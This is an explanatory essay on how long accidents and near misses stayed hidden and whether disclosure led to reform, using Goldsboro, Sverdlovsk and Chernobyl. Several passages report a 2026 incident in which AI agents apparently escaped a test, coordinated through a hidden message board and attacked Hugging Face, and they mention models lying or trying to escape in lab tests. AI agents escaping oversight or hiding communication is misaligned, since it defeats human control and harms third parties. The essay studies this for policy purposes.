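# Concealed Accidents and Near Misses: How Long They Stayed Hidden, What Exposed Them and What Changed

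## What it means to conceal an accident, and how the claim can be tested

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and newspapers reported the crash within days. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had kept one of the bombs from exploding, and that finding stayed classified for decades.

Armies, laboratories, manufacturers and internet companies have all hidden accidents and near misses from regulators and the public. People who write about these episodes often say that nobody reformed anything until the secret came out. Six cases between 1961 and 2026 can be used to test this claim, although the test is limited by a selection effect, because nobody can study concealed events that never came out.

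A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, by luck or because a last remaining safeguard held. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) similarly define AI incidents to include both events that did harm and events that could have done harm but did not. Their definition is only a working one, and as of July 2025 they found no consensus on what an AI incident is.

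*Concealment* means withholding an event, its cause, its severity or an internal finding from people who had a right to know, or a strong interest in knowing. An organisation can conceal something by staying silent, without lying, or by classifying it as secret, even if many people would think the secrecy justified. It must know about something to conceal it, so an organisation that has failed to notice its own accident may be negligent but is not yet concealing it.

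*Notification* means telling a regulator, a government or an affected party. *Disclosure* means that the public learns of the matter, whether or not the organisation wanted this. Notification can happen without disclosure. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported a break-in to its local police in July 2026, before it knew who was responsible. That report was notification, and the company's public statement on 16 July was disclosure. If Hugging Face had told only the police, the public might have heard nothing. Where a state keeps the secret, as at Goldsboro, telling the government means little, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone told the legislature or another country.

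*Reform* means a change in rules, design, oversight or practice meant to prevent a repeat. Apologies, fines and hearings do not count, although they sometimes lead to reform.

### What an organisation can hide

An organisation can hide the event itself, as Texas A&M University did when it failed to report infections among its biodefence laboratory workers to the federal agency that oversaw the work.

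Sometimes the event is too visible to hide, and the secret is its *cause*. After the 1979 anthrax deaths in the city of Sverdlovsk, Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat and hid the escape of spores from a military plant. At Goldsboro, the event and its cause were both fairly plain, but the government hid the accident's *severity*, namely how close the bomb had come to exploding.

The last thing an organisation can conceal is *research that shows a risk*, which it may hold before anything has gone wrong. In Wei and Heim's scheme, such research concerns a hazard, a condition that can lead to an incident. Facebook's studies of how Instagram affected teenagers belong here. The case of Boeing's MCAS, software that could push the nose of the 737 MAX down without the pilot's command, mostly belongs here too. Some Boeing employees knew before the first crash that MCAS had become more powerful than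 the company had told the regulator. After that crash, their knowledge also concerned the cause of an accident.

The AI case of 2026 is harder to place because the event, the party responsible and the detailed mechanism became public on three different days, so a single figure for how long it was secret would mislead. The case involved AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or using websites. Hugging Face made the event public on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that agents built on its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). On 24 July OpenAI was promising a technical report but gave no date for it (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). The report came out on 26 August.

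The Chernobyl accident stayed hidden for two days, and its severity for about four months. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, and the Soviet government admitted an accident under Swedish pressure. It continued to play down the severity and did not give a full account until 25 August. The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI, recounts this history in a study of whether disasters lead to treaties.

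### Five dates

Five dates are enough to describe the course of a case. The table defines them and gives an invented example in which a valve fails at a chemical works and gas drifts over an empty car park.

| Date | What it marks | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The accident or near miss happens | 1 March 2010: the valve fails |
| Discovery | The organisation learns of the event or the risk | 31 March 2010: an engineer finds the failure in the logs |
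| Notification | The organisation tells a regulator, a government or an affected party | 30 June 2010: the company tells the safety inspectorate |
| Disclosure | The matter becomes public | 31 March 2014: a newspaper obtains the inspectorate's file |
| Reform | A rule, design, form of oversight or practice changes | 1 January 2015: a second valve becomes compulsory |

The *detection lag* runs from the event to the organisation's own discovery of it, here 30 days. The *concealment interval* runs from that discovery to public knowledge, here four years. The inspectorate knew after three months, so for most of the four years the regulator also knew and did not tell the public. Better monitoring shortens the detection lag but not the concealment interval.

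The date of discovery is usually the hardest to fix. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, as summarised by Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, agents had been passing messages through an internal software server since May. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident that happened to wipe their message board, but the response team did not know that the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Whether OpenAI discovered the problem on 5 July depends on how discovery is defined. A reasonable rule is to date discovery from the day when someone responsible for the matter understood what had happened, and to record earlier signs separately. By that rule, at least some of the delay in this case was detection lag. However,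 the rule is lenient towards organisations that avoid looking.

Two other irregularities are common. A research finding may have no event behind it, so the interval starts with the finding and there is no lag to measure. A victim may also disclose the event before the responsible organisation has understood its own part in it. Arnold and Llerena's unanswered questions about the Hugging Face attack concern much the same intervals: how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, how long it took to stop it, and how quickly it alerted those affected. They point out that state laws requiring little more than a date and a brief summary are unlikely to produce the answers.

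### Two claims in one

The common claim joins two statements:

- (a) nobody reformed anything while the matter was secret;
- (b) disclosure caused the reform that followed.

Either can be true without the other. A manufacturer may quietly repair a design but resist a general rule until newspaper coverage forces it to accept one. It may also change nothing while the accident is hidden or after the scandal has passed.

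One dated change is enough to count against (a) if it falls between discovery and disclosure and documents tie it to the hidden event. The verdict should also reflect the scale of the change, since a new valve at one works is much less than a national rule. Finding no such change is only weak support for (a), because people who keep an accident secret tend to keep the repairs secret too, and any records of reform may still be closed.

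Claim (b) is about causes, so showing that reform came after disclosure does not prove it. The clearest evidence against it would be a disclosure that was followed by no reform. If reform did follow, a draft rule or budget line from before the disclosure would show that change was already under way. The claim would also be weaker if something else could have caused the reform, such as a second accident, a change of government, a lawsuit, or a regulator already acting on a private notification. It would be weaker too if similar organisations made the same reform without any exposure. The claim would be stronger if officials gave the disclosure as their reason and the reform addressed the particular fault that had been hidden.

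The hardest cases to interpret are those in which a disaster itself exposes what was hidden. Deaths and information then arrive together, and it is difficult to tell which led the regulator to act. Boeing's two crashes and Chernobyl both raise this problem. Two binding treaties, on early notification and on assistance, followed the Chernobyl explosion within five months. This timing seems to support (b) strongly, but fallout had also crossed borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already employed people who could draft a treaty. The Option Space gives these conditions much of the credit. It compares Chernobyl with the 2011 Fukushima accident, which had the same top rating on the international severity scale but led only to a non-binding action plan.

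Chemists' warning about the ozone layer is a clearer example, because the science was not secret. The hypothesis was public from 1974, but industry lobbying delayed regulation for about ten years, so a risk can evidently be public knowledge for a decade without much effect. The Montreal Protocol came in 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole.

### Warning shots and AI

Some proposals for AI policy depend on the answer, because they expect an alarming incident, or "warning shot", to move governments to act where arguments have so far failed. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as a "non-existential public display of misalignment", where misalignment means that an AI model acts against the intentions or instructions of the people who built or use it. The Option Space applies the term more widely, to any event that makes extreme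 future risks salient. It also gives the usual argument, which is that policymakers struggle to take the risk seriously because it is abstract and sounds like science fiction, but a clear case of harm would make it credible and create enough urgency to overcome the political obstacles.

*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that governments are reactive by design, and that pauses or mandatory oversight may become possible to discuss only after a concrete incident. It cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who once made stronger action conditional on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots* expresses the hope that governments can be ready to shut development down within weeks of a sufficiently frightening event. The Option Space quotes John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI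 Safety, wishing for such an event: "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it." *Radical Optionality* is more cautious. It proposes avoiding overregulation for now while building up the government's information and powers, so that the government can regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

All of this works only if someone outside the company hears of the incident, which is not guaranteed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how companies use AI models internally, often before releasing them. Unlike public products, which leave traces in user reports, press coverage and outside research, information about internal deployment comes out "only when companies choose to disclose". The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes letting selected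 government bodies see companies' internal usage policies, partly to provide early warning.

Whether outsiders learn of an incident can depend on where it happens. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the Hugging Face attack mainly to a research model that existed only inside the company. Outsiders noticed because the agents attacked another firm, which made the attack public. Had the agents never left OpenAI's own systems, the company could have decided whether anyone heard of it. OpenAI did publish a long account and called the incident a warning shot. But Arnold and Llerena see a perverse incentive in voluntary disclosure, because companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a sceptical analysis from mid-2026, raises a related problem with misuse. If someone made a pathogen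 with the help of an AI model, the best evidence might be in the provider's own records, and the provider "may prefer to conceal the misuse".

Other sceptics doubt (b), the claim that a fully public warning would work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued from the example of COVID-19 in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). Governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even after the pandemic killed tens of millions of people and even though no large industry backs the research. He expected coordination on AI to be harder still because enormous commercial forces support it. In reply, commenters cited the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of the Y2K computer bug and the tracking of asteroids. One objected that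 a government can do one task well and still fail at an easier one.

COVID-19 seems a weaker test than Soares makes it. Nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory, so the public never had clear evidence against laboratory research, whereas the source of Chernobyl's fallout was unmistakable. Soares's side can reply that AI incidents will be murky too. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, says that warnings are unlikely to be clear and that earlier ones, such as models that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests, drew little reaction. It grants that politicians who had prepared might use a minor AI disaster to win a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), much as American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the attacks of 2001. But it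 warns that the response to a shock could also be feeble or backfire, and cites the handling of COVID-19. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) makes a related complaint about the events of July 2026, arguing that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

Insiders may also misjudge near misses. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* notes that investigators of industrial disasters, such as explosions at steel plants, regularly find a string of earlier warnings. Nothing very bad had come of those warnings, and the people on site, who had reasons to ignore them, concluded that the danger was exaggerated. If insiders usually read near misses this way, a company that keeps one to itself leaves the judgement to the people most likely to underestimate the danger.

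## The Goldsboro hydrogen bombs, 1961

In the early 1960s the US Air Force kept B-52 bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy them all on the ground. It called the practice *airborne alert*. On the night of 23–24 January 1961 one of these bombers was flying over the Atlantic with a crew of eight and two Mark 39 bombs. Each bomb had a yield of about 3.8 megatons, roughly 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

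The Sandia Corporation, which ran the laboratory responsible for the bombs' safety devices, had an engineer at the site within a day. According to his report, Bickelman (1961), *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*, a tanker crew refuelling the bomber noticed fuel leaking from its right wing. The base told the pilot to stay over the ocean and burn off his excess fuel. Then the leak became a rupture, the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes, and the base called him in to land. He was testing his control of the plane at about 10,000 feet, a normal precaution, when all or part of a wing apparently came off.

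Five of the eight men survived. WTKR's *Newly declassified report details how two nuclear bombs nearly detonated* (2014) quotes the co-pilot, Richard Rardin, who remembered seeing "three or four other chutes against the glow of the wreckage". Both bombs were still on board when the men jumped, and they fell from the aircraft as it broke up. One came down by parachute and stood upright in a field with its nose 18 inches in the soil. The other fell freely and buried itself under a crater nine feet across.

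### How close the bombs came

In older nuclear bombs, the fissile core stayed outside the weapon until the crew needed it, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. The Mark 39s at Goldsboro were *sealed-pit* weapons, a newer type with the core permanently inside. Their safety depended on keeping electricity away from the detonators.

In a deliberate attack, the crew would first pull out a set of safing pins with a lanyard that ran to the cockpit. Two crew members would then operate two cockpit switches, which together sent a 28-volt signal that turned the Arm/Safe switch inside the bomb to "arm". As the bomb dropped away, its arming rods slid out and set off a small generator, which started a low-voltage battery and a timer. Once the bomb had fallen far enough, a pressure switch closed and let current flow through the Arm/Safe switch to the circuit that fired the detonators. After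 42 seconds, the timer started a 2,500-volt battery to charge that circuit. A crush switch in the nose fired the bomb when it hit the ground.

The crew had sent no arming signal and the pins were in place, but the aircraft's break-up pulled on the lanyard and drew them out. The table shows the state in which Sandia found the main parts.

| Part | Parachute bomb | Free-falling bomb |
|---|---|---|
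| Safing pins and arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran its full time | Stopped on impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/Safe switch | At "safe" | Indicator at "arm", but the contacts had never moved there |

The pressure switch in the parachute bomb had also closed. When the nose struck the ground, only a charge in the firing circuit was missing, because the Arm/Safe switch had blocked the current.

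The impact turned the free-falling bomb's switch indicator to "arm", but it also wrecked the contacts that would have had to carry the current, and the high-voltage battery was dead. When the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) made the Sandia analysis of the switch public, the editor at first took this bomb for the closer call because of its indicator. He corrected the page within two days, after hearing from the journalist Eric Schlosser. The first people at the crater assumed that the bomb's conventional explosive had gone off, but Bickelman concluded from the recovered parts that it had not. A secret 1987 Sandia review by R. N. Brodie still stated that it had, so his finding seems to have been forgotten even within the laboratory.

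The parachute bomb is the one experts have argued about. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote that a single crude, low-voltage switch had "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* reports that Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb, of which one did nothing in the air and two were disabled when the aircraft broke up. Jones thought it credible that a short circuit in a disintegrating aircraft could have sent current down the "arm" line and turned the last switch.

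Others call this hysteria. A blog on nuclear weapons accidents, quoted at length in the forum thread *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961*, points out that two crew members had to apply a specific voltage for a specific time before the switch would turn. It rejects the popular claim that the bomb passed through five of six safety devices. Bickelman's report described the safety features of both bombs as having behaved normally, and the Arm/Safe switch as the primary safing device, which had done its job.

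The critics are right about how the switch was supposed to work, but Jones was worried that a stray current could operate it without any action by the crew. In an internal Sandia film that the historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *The final switch* (2013), an engineer mentions some thirty other incidents in which a switch of this kind had operated by accident. Those incidents make an accidental arming at Goldsboro plausible, but they don't show how probable it was.

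The critics also have a point about the counting. People have variously said that three of four safeguards failed, or five of six, or six of seven, which makes it sound as though each failed separately. According to Brodie's review, in the extract that Wellerstein prints, once the break-up had pulled the pin and the bomb had fallen out, the batteries, the timer and the rest "followed as a natural consequence". One event had removed several protections together. It could perhaps have removed the last one too, which is a better reason for concern than any of the counts.

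### What the public knew, and when

The Air Force issued press releases about the Goldsboro accident at once, although the usual story is that the government hid it for half a century. That evening, local newspapers reported the crash and the presence of two nuclear weapons. The banner headline in the *Greensboro Record* was "Jet Carrying A-Weapons Crashes", according to *Document reveals 1961 nuclear close call over North Carolina*. The papers also carried an assurance that both weapons were safe. Bickelman noted that they dropped the subject as no longer newsworthy after a second day of human-interest stories.

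The severity of the accident, meaning how much of the arming sequence had run, stayed secret. The Air Force said at the time that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion, and the military kept saying so for years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The US nearly nuked North Carolina*. One older summary described the bombs as lacking their nuclear capsules, which would have made a nuclear explosion impossible. *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* corrects this, noting that only bombs with removable cores had capsules and that the Goldsboro weapons were most likely sealed-pit models.

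People inside the government learned of the near miss almost immediately. The disposal team found the parachute bomb's switch at "safe" on the first day, and specialists examined its other components on 25 and 26 January. Bickelman and a colleague from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that developed the weapons, then went straight to Washington to brief AEC and Defense Department officials. The distribution list of his report includes weapons laboratories, the AEC and military offices but nobody in Congress, although members may have heard in other ways.

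The public learned of the danger in pieces.

| Date | What came out | Who could learn of it | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 1961 | The crash and the two bombs | The public | Same day |
| 1960s | A popular account of the near miss, with errors | The public | Under nine years |
| January 1963 | Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's account at a closed meeting | Defense and State Department officials | Two years |
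| 1969 | Jones's memorandum | People with clearance | Eight years |
| 1983 | McNamara's statement that the bomb had passed six of seven steps | The public | 22 years |
| Before September 2013 | Notes of McNamara's 1963 meeting, posted online | The public | Less than 52 years and eight months |
| September 2013 | Jones's memorandum | The public | 52 years and eight months |

Jones wrote his memorandum as a commentary on the popular account. He corrected its mistakes, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed with its main point. In 1969 the public had that alarming account and the Air Force's denials, but not the memorandum, which showed that the account was broadly right. McNamara had told the closed meeting in 1963 that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had averted an explosion. Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* mentions his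 later public statement, which was much stronger evidence than a rumour because he had run the Pentagon.

Schlosser obtained the memorandum through a Freedom of Information Act request while researching *Command and Control*, his book on nuclear accidents. The *Guardian* published it on 20 September 2013. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, saw "nothing new" in the coverage that followed (Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013)). For specialists he was probably right, because the National Security Archive had already posted the notes of McNamara's 1963 meeting, as Wellerstein mentions. The memorandum added a technical assessment by Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia. The concealment interval for that assessment is about 52 years, the longest of the six cases. The interval is somewhat shorter if the meeting notes count as disclosure, and 22 years if McNamara's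 public statement is enough. It is shorter still if the popular account counts, though officials were contradicting that account at the time.

### Safety changes made in secret

Several safety changes were tied to Goldsboro before the disclosures, which contradicts claim (a), that nobody reformed anything while the matter was secret. The earliest was proposed within weeks of the crash, when a second Sandia report of February 1961 recommended speeding up a modification called ALT 197 for all bombs of the same family on airborne alert. ALT 197 removed the lanyards and installed a new Arm/Safe switch, which also kept the low-voltage battery from starting while the switch was at "safe". However, the Air Force and the AEC had begun this programme before the crash and had not yet reached the two Goldsboro bombs, so the accident can at most have sped it up.

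Permissive action links, coded locks that keep a bomb from working until someone enters the code, are a weaker example. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation presents them as part of President Kennedy's response to such dangers. However, Sandia's own safety history, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), dates their arrival to 1960–1962, so work on them began before Goldsboro. Their main purpose was to stop a rogue soldier or an ally from using American weapons stationed abroad, whereas Goldsboro raised the fear that a bomb might arm itself without human action.

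The change that most directly addressed the Goldsboro problem came seven years later. On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the AEC, issued numerical safety standards for nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Brodie's review, the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was to be no more than one in a million per year for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more, which works out at one in ten billion per weapon per year. The limit applied to "abnormal environments", such as crashes and fires, as well as to normal handling. Walske did not tell designers how to meet it, and he expected no increase in the time or cost of developing weapons.

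Sandia set up a safety programme the same year and worked out a new electrical design, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* describes as the principle of strong links, weak links and an exclusion region:

- A *strong link* is a switch that survives a crash or fire and closes only on a signal that stray current is very unlikely to imitate.
- A *weak link* is a part that the bomb needs in order to fire and that fails early in a fire or crash, so that the bomb goes dead before the strong link gives way.
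- The *exclusion region* is a barrier that keeps stray electricity away from the detonators.

This design dealt with the weakness that Jones described. The documents also connect it to the same component, the Arm/Safe switch. Sandia began studying the safety of existing weapons in abnormal environments in 1970, and later gave priority to bombs carried by aircraft because their Arm/Safe switches had so often malfunctioned and so many of the aircraft had crashed. All this happened decades before the public saw Jones's memorandum, so (a) is false for Goldsboro if taken literally.

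But very little of it reached the bombs already in service. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, warned in a letter that seven air-delivered weapons needed replacement or repair. The Pentagon and the AEC responded with "mostly delaying actions", according to the National Security Archive (2022), which draws on Stevens's history. To make their case, Sandia staff showed officials a board of weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing. Donald Cotter, who by then chaired Walske's old committee, and other defence officials took the briefing as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. They reacted so angrily that, in Stevens's words, "their comments defied reason". Sandia engineers have since turned the briefing into a conference tutorial, *Nuclear Weapon Safety*.

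A formal review in the mid-1970s found that nobody could predict when an accident would set off any of the existing weapons. Senior officials reasoned that because no accidental detonation had ever occurred, more studies and gradual improvement would be enough. People at industrial sites often draw the same inference from near misses before a disaster. Sandia then named four weapons whose problems it considered "time urgent": the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket. The Defense Department accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, eighteen years after Goldsboro. Some improvements followed, but the four weapons still worried Brodie when he wrote his review.

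The resistance seems to have come mainly from a conflict between safety and readiness, which most of those involved acknowledged. A 1959 Sandia study described nuclear safety as a matter of "playing percentages", because bombs that were useful at a moment's notice could not be perfectly safe. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, wrote that year that the chance of an accidental detonation was "extremely remote". He also wanted to remove the lanyards, because he thought other arrangements would work better in operations. If he had got his way sooner, the break-up at Goldsboro might not have pulled the pins. Some Air Force officers also took offence at the new devices. When Sandia staff called one type "goofproofers", officers told them that the service had no "goof off" personnel.

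Secrecy also played some part, because it kept information from engineers as well as the public. The 1959 study had to get accident data from armed services that were reluctant to share it, and recommended a permanent channel for sending accident reports to the AEC. Decades later, Stevens wrote his history for weapons specialists and tried to keep its classification low so that more of them could read it, but the Department of Energy raised the classification to secret.

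Internal pressure sometimes worked. A safety review of the Navy's Polaris A-3 missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with its circuits and launch it without authority. Richard Shay, an AEC official, objected that the Navy's proposed fix was not enough, and Walske agreed. The Navy then had to make changes across the fleet that cost millions of dollars. No leak or newspaper was involved. Shay had an official role in the review and a senior ally in the Pentagon, whereas the Sandia engineers who complained about bombs in the 1970s needed the agreement of the officials they were criticising.

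### What accidents and publicity changed

Airborne alert continued for seven years after Goldsboro. Less than two months after the crash, another B-52 carrying two nuclear weapons crashed near Yuba City, California. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Kennedy ordered a reduction in alert activity, but bombers kept flying with live weapons. In January 1966, one collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain. Conventional explosives in some of its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, and another bomb was lost in the Mediterranean for months. On 21 January 1968, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland, where its four bombs broke up and spread radioactive debris. The Pentagon then stopped the flights.

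McNamara was Secretary of Defense for nearly all of this time. He had known since at least January 1963 how narrow the escape at Goldsboro had been, so the men who could have ended airborne alert had the information. Palomares and Thule added contamination on foreign soil, large clean-ups and a diplomatic furore that the US government could not avoid. The National Security Archive credits the two accidents with prompting the safety review of the late 1960s. Stevens dates the work on numerical standards to 1967–1968, which suggests that Palomares had prompted it before Thule happened. By the time Jones wrote that the Mark 39 "did not possess adequate safety" for airborne alert, the Air Force had retired the bomb and stopped the flights.

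This partly supports (b), the claim that disclosure causes reform. The accidents were public and reform followed, but the accidents also did physical and diplomatic damage, which a newspaper report about a switch would not have done. Nobody can say whether publishing the Goldsboro findings in 1961 would have grounded the alert bombers, but it would have given critics of the flights a strong argument seven years earlier.

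A better test came in 1990, when the press exposed a danger that had not yet led to an accident. The W69 was the nuclear warhead of a short-range missile that B-52s carried on alert. Safety specialists had raised doubts about it, and senior officials at the Pentagon and the Energy Department had taken what Stevens called "evasive actions". Then Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified before Congress, and the *Washington Post* publicized the issue. By the end of 1990, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney had permanently banned loading these missiles on alert B-52s in peacetime.

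The order and the timing fit (b) well, because the reform addressed the danger that officials had been avoiding. The newspaper's contribution is harder to judge. Glenn and the laboratory directors were also applying pressure, and a panel of experts reported to the U.S. Congress that government reviews in 1985 and 1988 had already pressed long-standing concerns about the stockpile. The Cold War was ending too, so taking missiles off bombers was a smaller loss to the military than it would have been a decade before. The National Security Archive gives the most weight to the combination of congressional intervention and leaks, which seems fair. The *Post* probably sped up a decision that officials could otherwise have put off for some time.

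The Guardian's publication in 2013 had no comparable effect. It drew worldwide coverage, and more documents followed, including a fuller set of Sandia reports in 2021, but it led to no known change in the rules, design or handling of American nuclear weapons. This is only weak evidence against (b), because the Mark 39 had been out of service for 47 years and airborne alert had been over for 45, so the specific faults no longer existed. According to Wellerstein, Schlosser thought some weapons still in the arsenal had unsettling features. But a memorandum about a retired bomb gave officials no particular reason to act on them. Censors had removed much of the section on Goldsboro even from the version of Stevens's history that the government released in 2022.

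## The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1979

In the spring of 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city of 1.2 million in the Urals. When the Americans asked, Soviet officials admitted to the outbreak but concealed the cause, blaming tainted meat. The anthrax came from a military microbiology institute in the south of the city, known as Compound 19.

Anthrax is a disease of sheep, cattle and other grazing animals, caused by a bacterium whose spores can survive in soil for many years. People usually catch it through the skin, by handling infected animals or their hides. They can also catch it by eating infected meat or breathing in spores, and both of these forms are usually fatal without treatment. Weapons scientists took an early interest in the spores because they keep well in storage and are easily inhaled once ground fine. The Soviet Union had signed the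 Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, so an honest account of the accident might have exposed a breach of the treaty.

### The release and the emergency response

Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* gives the fullest account of the accident, reconstructed from interviews with people who worked in the city or knew staff at the institute. Its authors include two scientists who studied the outbreak and its victims' tissue. On 2 April 1979, the day crew of a unit that dried and ground anthrax spores removed two filters from an exhaust system to check them. The crew later claimed to have told the operations centre not to run that dryer, but the night crew never got the message and started production. Another filter clogged and burst. A worker noticed the jump in air pressure, and the 30 or 40 people on shift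 rushed to stop the process. Shutting it down took three hours, while spores escaped from a 25-metre chimney.

A retired counterintelligence officer gave a Russian journalist a shorter version, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted in 2021. He said telephone taps on the laboratory had revealed that a technician forgot to replace a safety filter. The two versions agree about the filter, but both are second-hand, and no foreigner has been inside the compound. The night shift also fits badly with the epidemiological evidence, which points to a daytime release.

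The first patients reached hospital on 4 April. Doctors mistook the first two cases for intestinal blockage. Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious disease specialist who came from Moscow, made a provisional diagnosis of anthrax on 7 April, and laboratory tests confirmed it three or four days later. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. Patients typically died about three days after their first symptoms, and people kept falling ill until mid-May.

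Civilian officials ran a large emergency response. They set aside parts of City Hospital No. 40 for anthrax patients, gave antibiotics to patients' households and buried the dead in one sector of a cemetery, in coffins with chlorinated lime. From mid-April, clinics in the worst-hit district offered a vaccine to 59,000 healthy adults, and about 80 per cent took at least one dose. Police stopped vehicles at checkpoints and confiscated uninspected meat, which posters and newspapers warned people not to buy.

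Some of this work made little sense if meat was to blame. In the neighbourhood where most patients lived, fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings, and workmen asphalted several dirt streets. A leaflet dated 18 April mentioned a lung form of anthrax, but its advice dealt only with animals, meat and cleanliness.

Some people may have died because of the false explanation. The 1994 study gives the first day of illness for 50 of the dead, and 39 of them fell ill a week or more after 2 April. Antibiotics can stop the disease if treatment starts early enough, so a prompt warning to people downwind would have left time to treat many of them. Instead, households got antibiotics only after a member had fallen ill.

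### Who knew what

Some people at Compound 19 knew the cause within hours, so the detection lag was negligible. According to Scientific American, the leader of the night crew told the commander, General V. V. Mikhaylov, who told the Defence Ministry in Moscow and was ordered to keep quiet. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who led the 1994 study, thinks instead that the lie began at the compound and Moscow learned the truth later. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he reasoned that a commander who had just killed dozens of Soviet citizens would have denied it to his superiors. This is a guess, and Meselson cites no record of what the commander told Moscow. American intelligence reported that Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov visited the city afterwards, which would be surprising if bad meat had caused the outbreak.

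The army told local hospitals only to prepare for some kind of infectious disease, according to Dawn, and left health officials to work out the rest, which several did quickly. Viktor Romanenko, who worked for the city's epidemiological service, told the New York Times that the pattern and timing of the cases pointed to a single airborne release. "We all understood that this was utter nonsense," he said of the official explanation, but he and his colleagues spent months seizing and testing meat.

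The KGB, the Soviet secret police, took away hospital and public health records. Raisa Smirnova, who worked at a nearby ceramics factory, was unconscious for a week but survived. Before she could go home, she had to sign a promise not to discuss the events for 25 years.

Boris Yeltsin, later president of Russia, ran the Communist Party in the region in 1979. He said in 1992 that the KGB had privately admitted the military's responsibility and that he went to its chief, Yuri Andropov, about it. But as Meselson remembers Yeltsin's book, Yeltsin asked Andropov for the cause and never heard back, so it is unclear when Yeltsin learned the truth.

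It is also unclear how much the senior doctors from Moscow knew. Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister who took charge, and Nikiforov later assured foreigners there was no sign of inhaled anthrax, although the autopsies had found many. Olga Yampolskaya, Nikiforov's assistant, interpreted at the talks where they gave Meselson this account and later co-authored the study that refuted it.

### The false account abroad

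Word of the accident first got out through émigrés. In October 1979 *Posev*, a Russian-language publication in Frankfurt, ran a short report, without details, of a germ accident somewhere in Russia. The same month the CIA recorded an émigré's rumour of 40 to 60 deaths connected with a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk. Wampler and Blanton (2001) published these early documents in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*. In January 1980 *Posev* correctly identified the city and month of the accident, but its claims of an explosion at a military plant and about a thousand deaths were wrong.

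American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring, and found roadblocks and what appeared to be decontamination trucks around Compound 19. In mid-March 1980 the US embassy asked the Soviet Foreign Ministry what had happened, but White House leaks put the accusation on front pages before the reply arrived. The reply blamed the illegal sale of meat from infected animals. The Soviet news agency Tass answered the accusation with an article called "A Germ of Lying". Later that year a Soviet legal journal described how two people were tried and sentenced for selling such meat. Under President Reagan, the US government made the outbreak the main basis for its annual charge that Moscow was violating the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79*.

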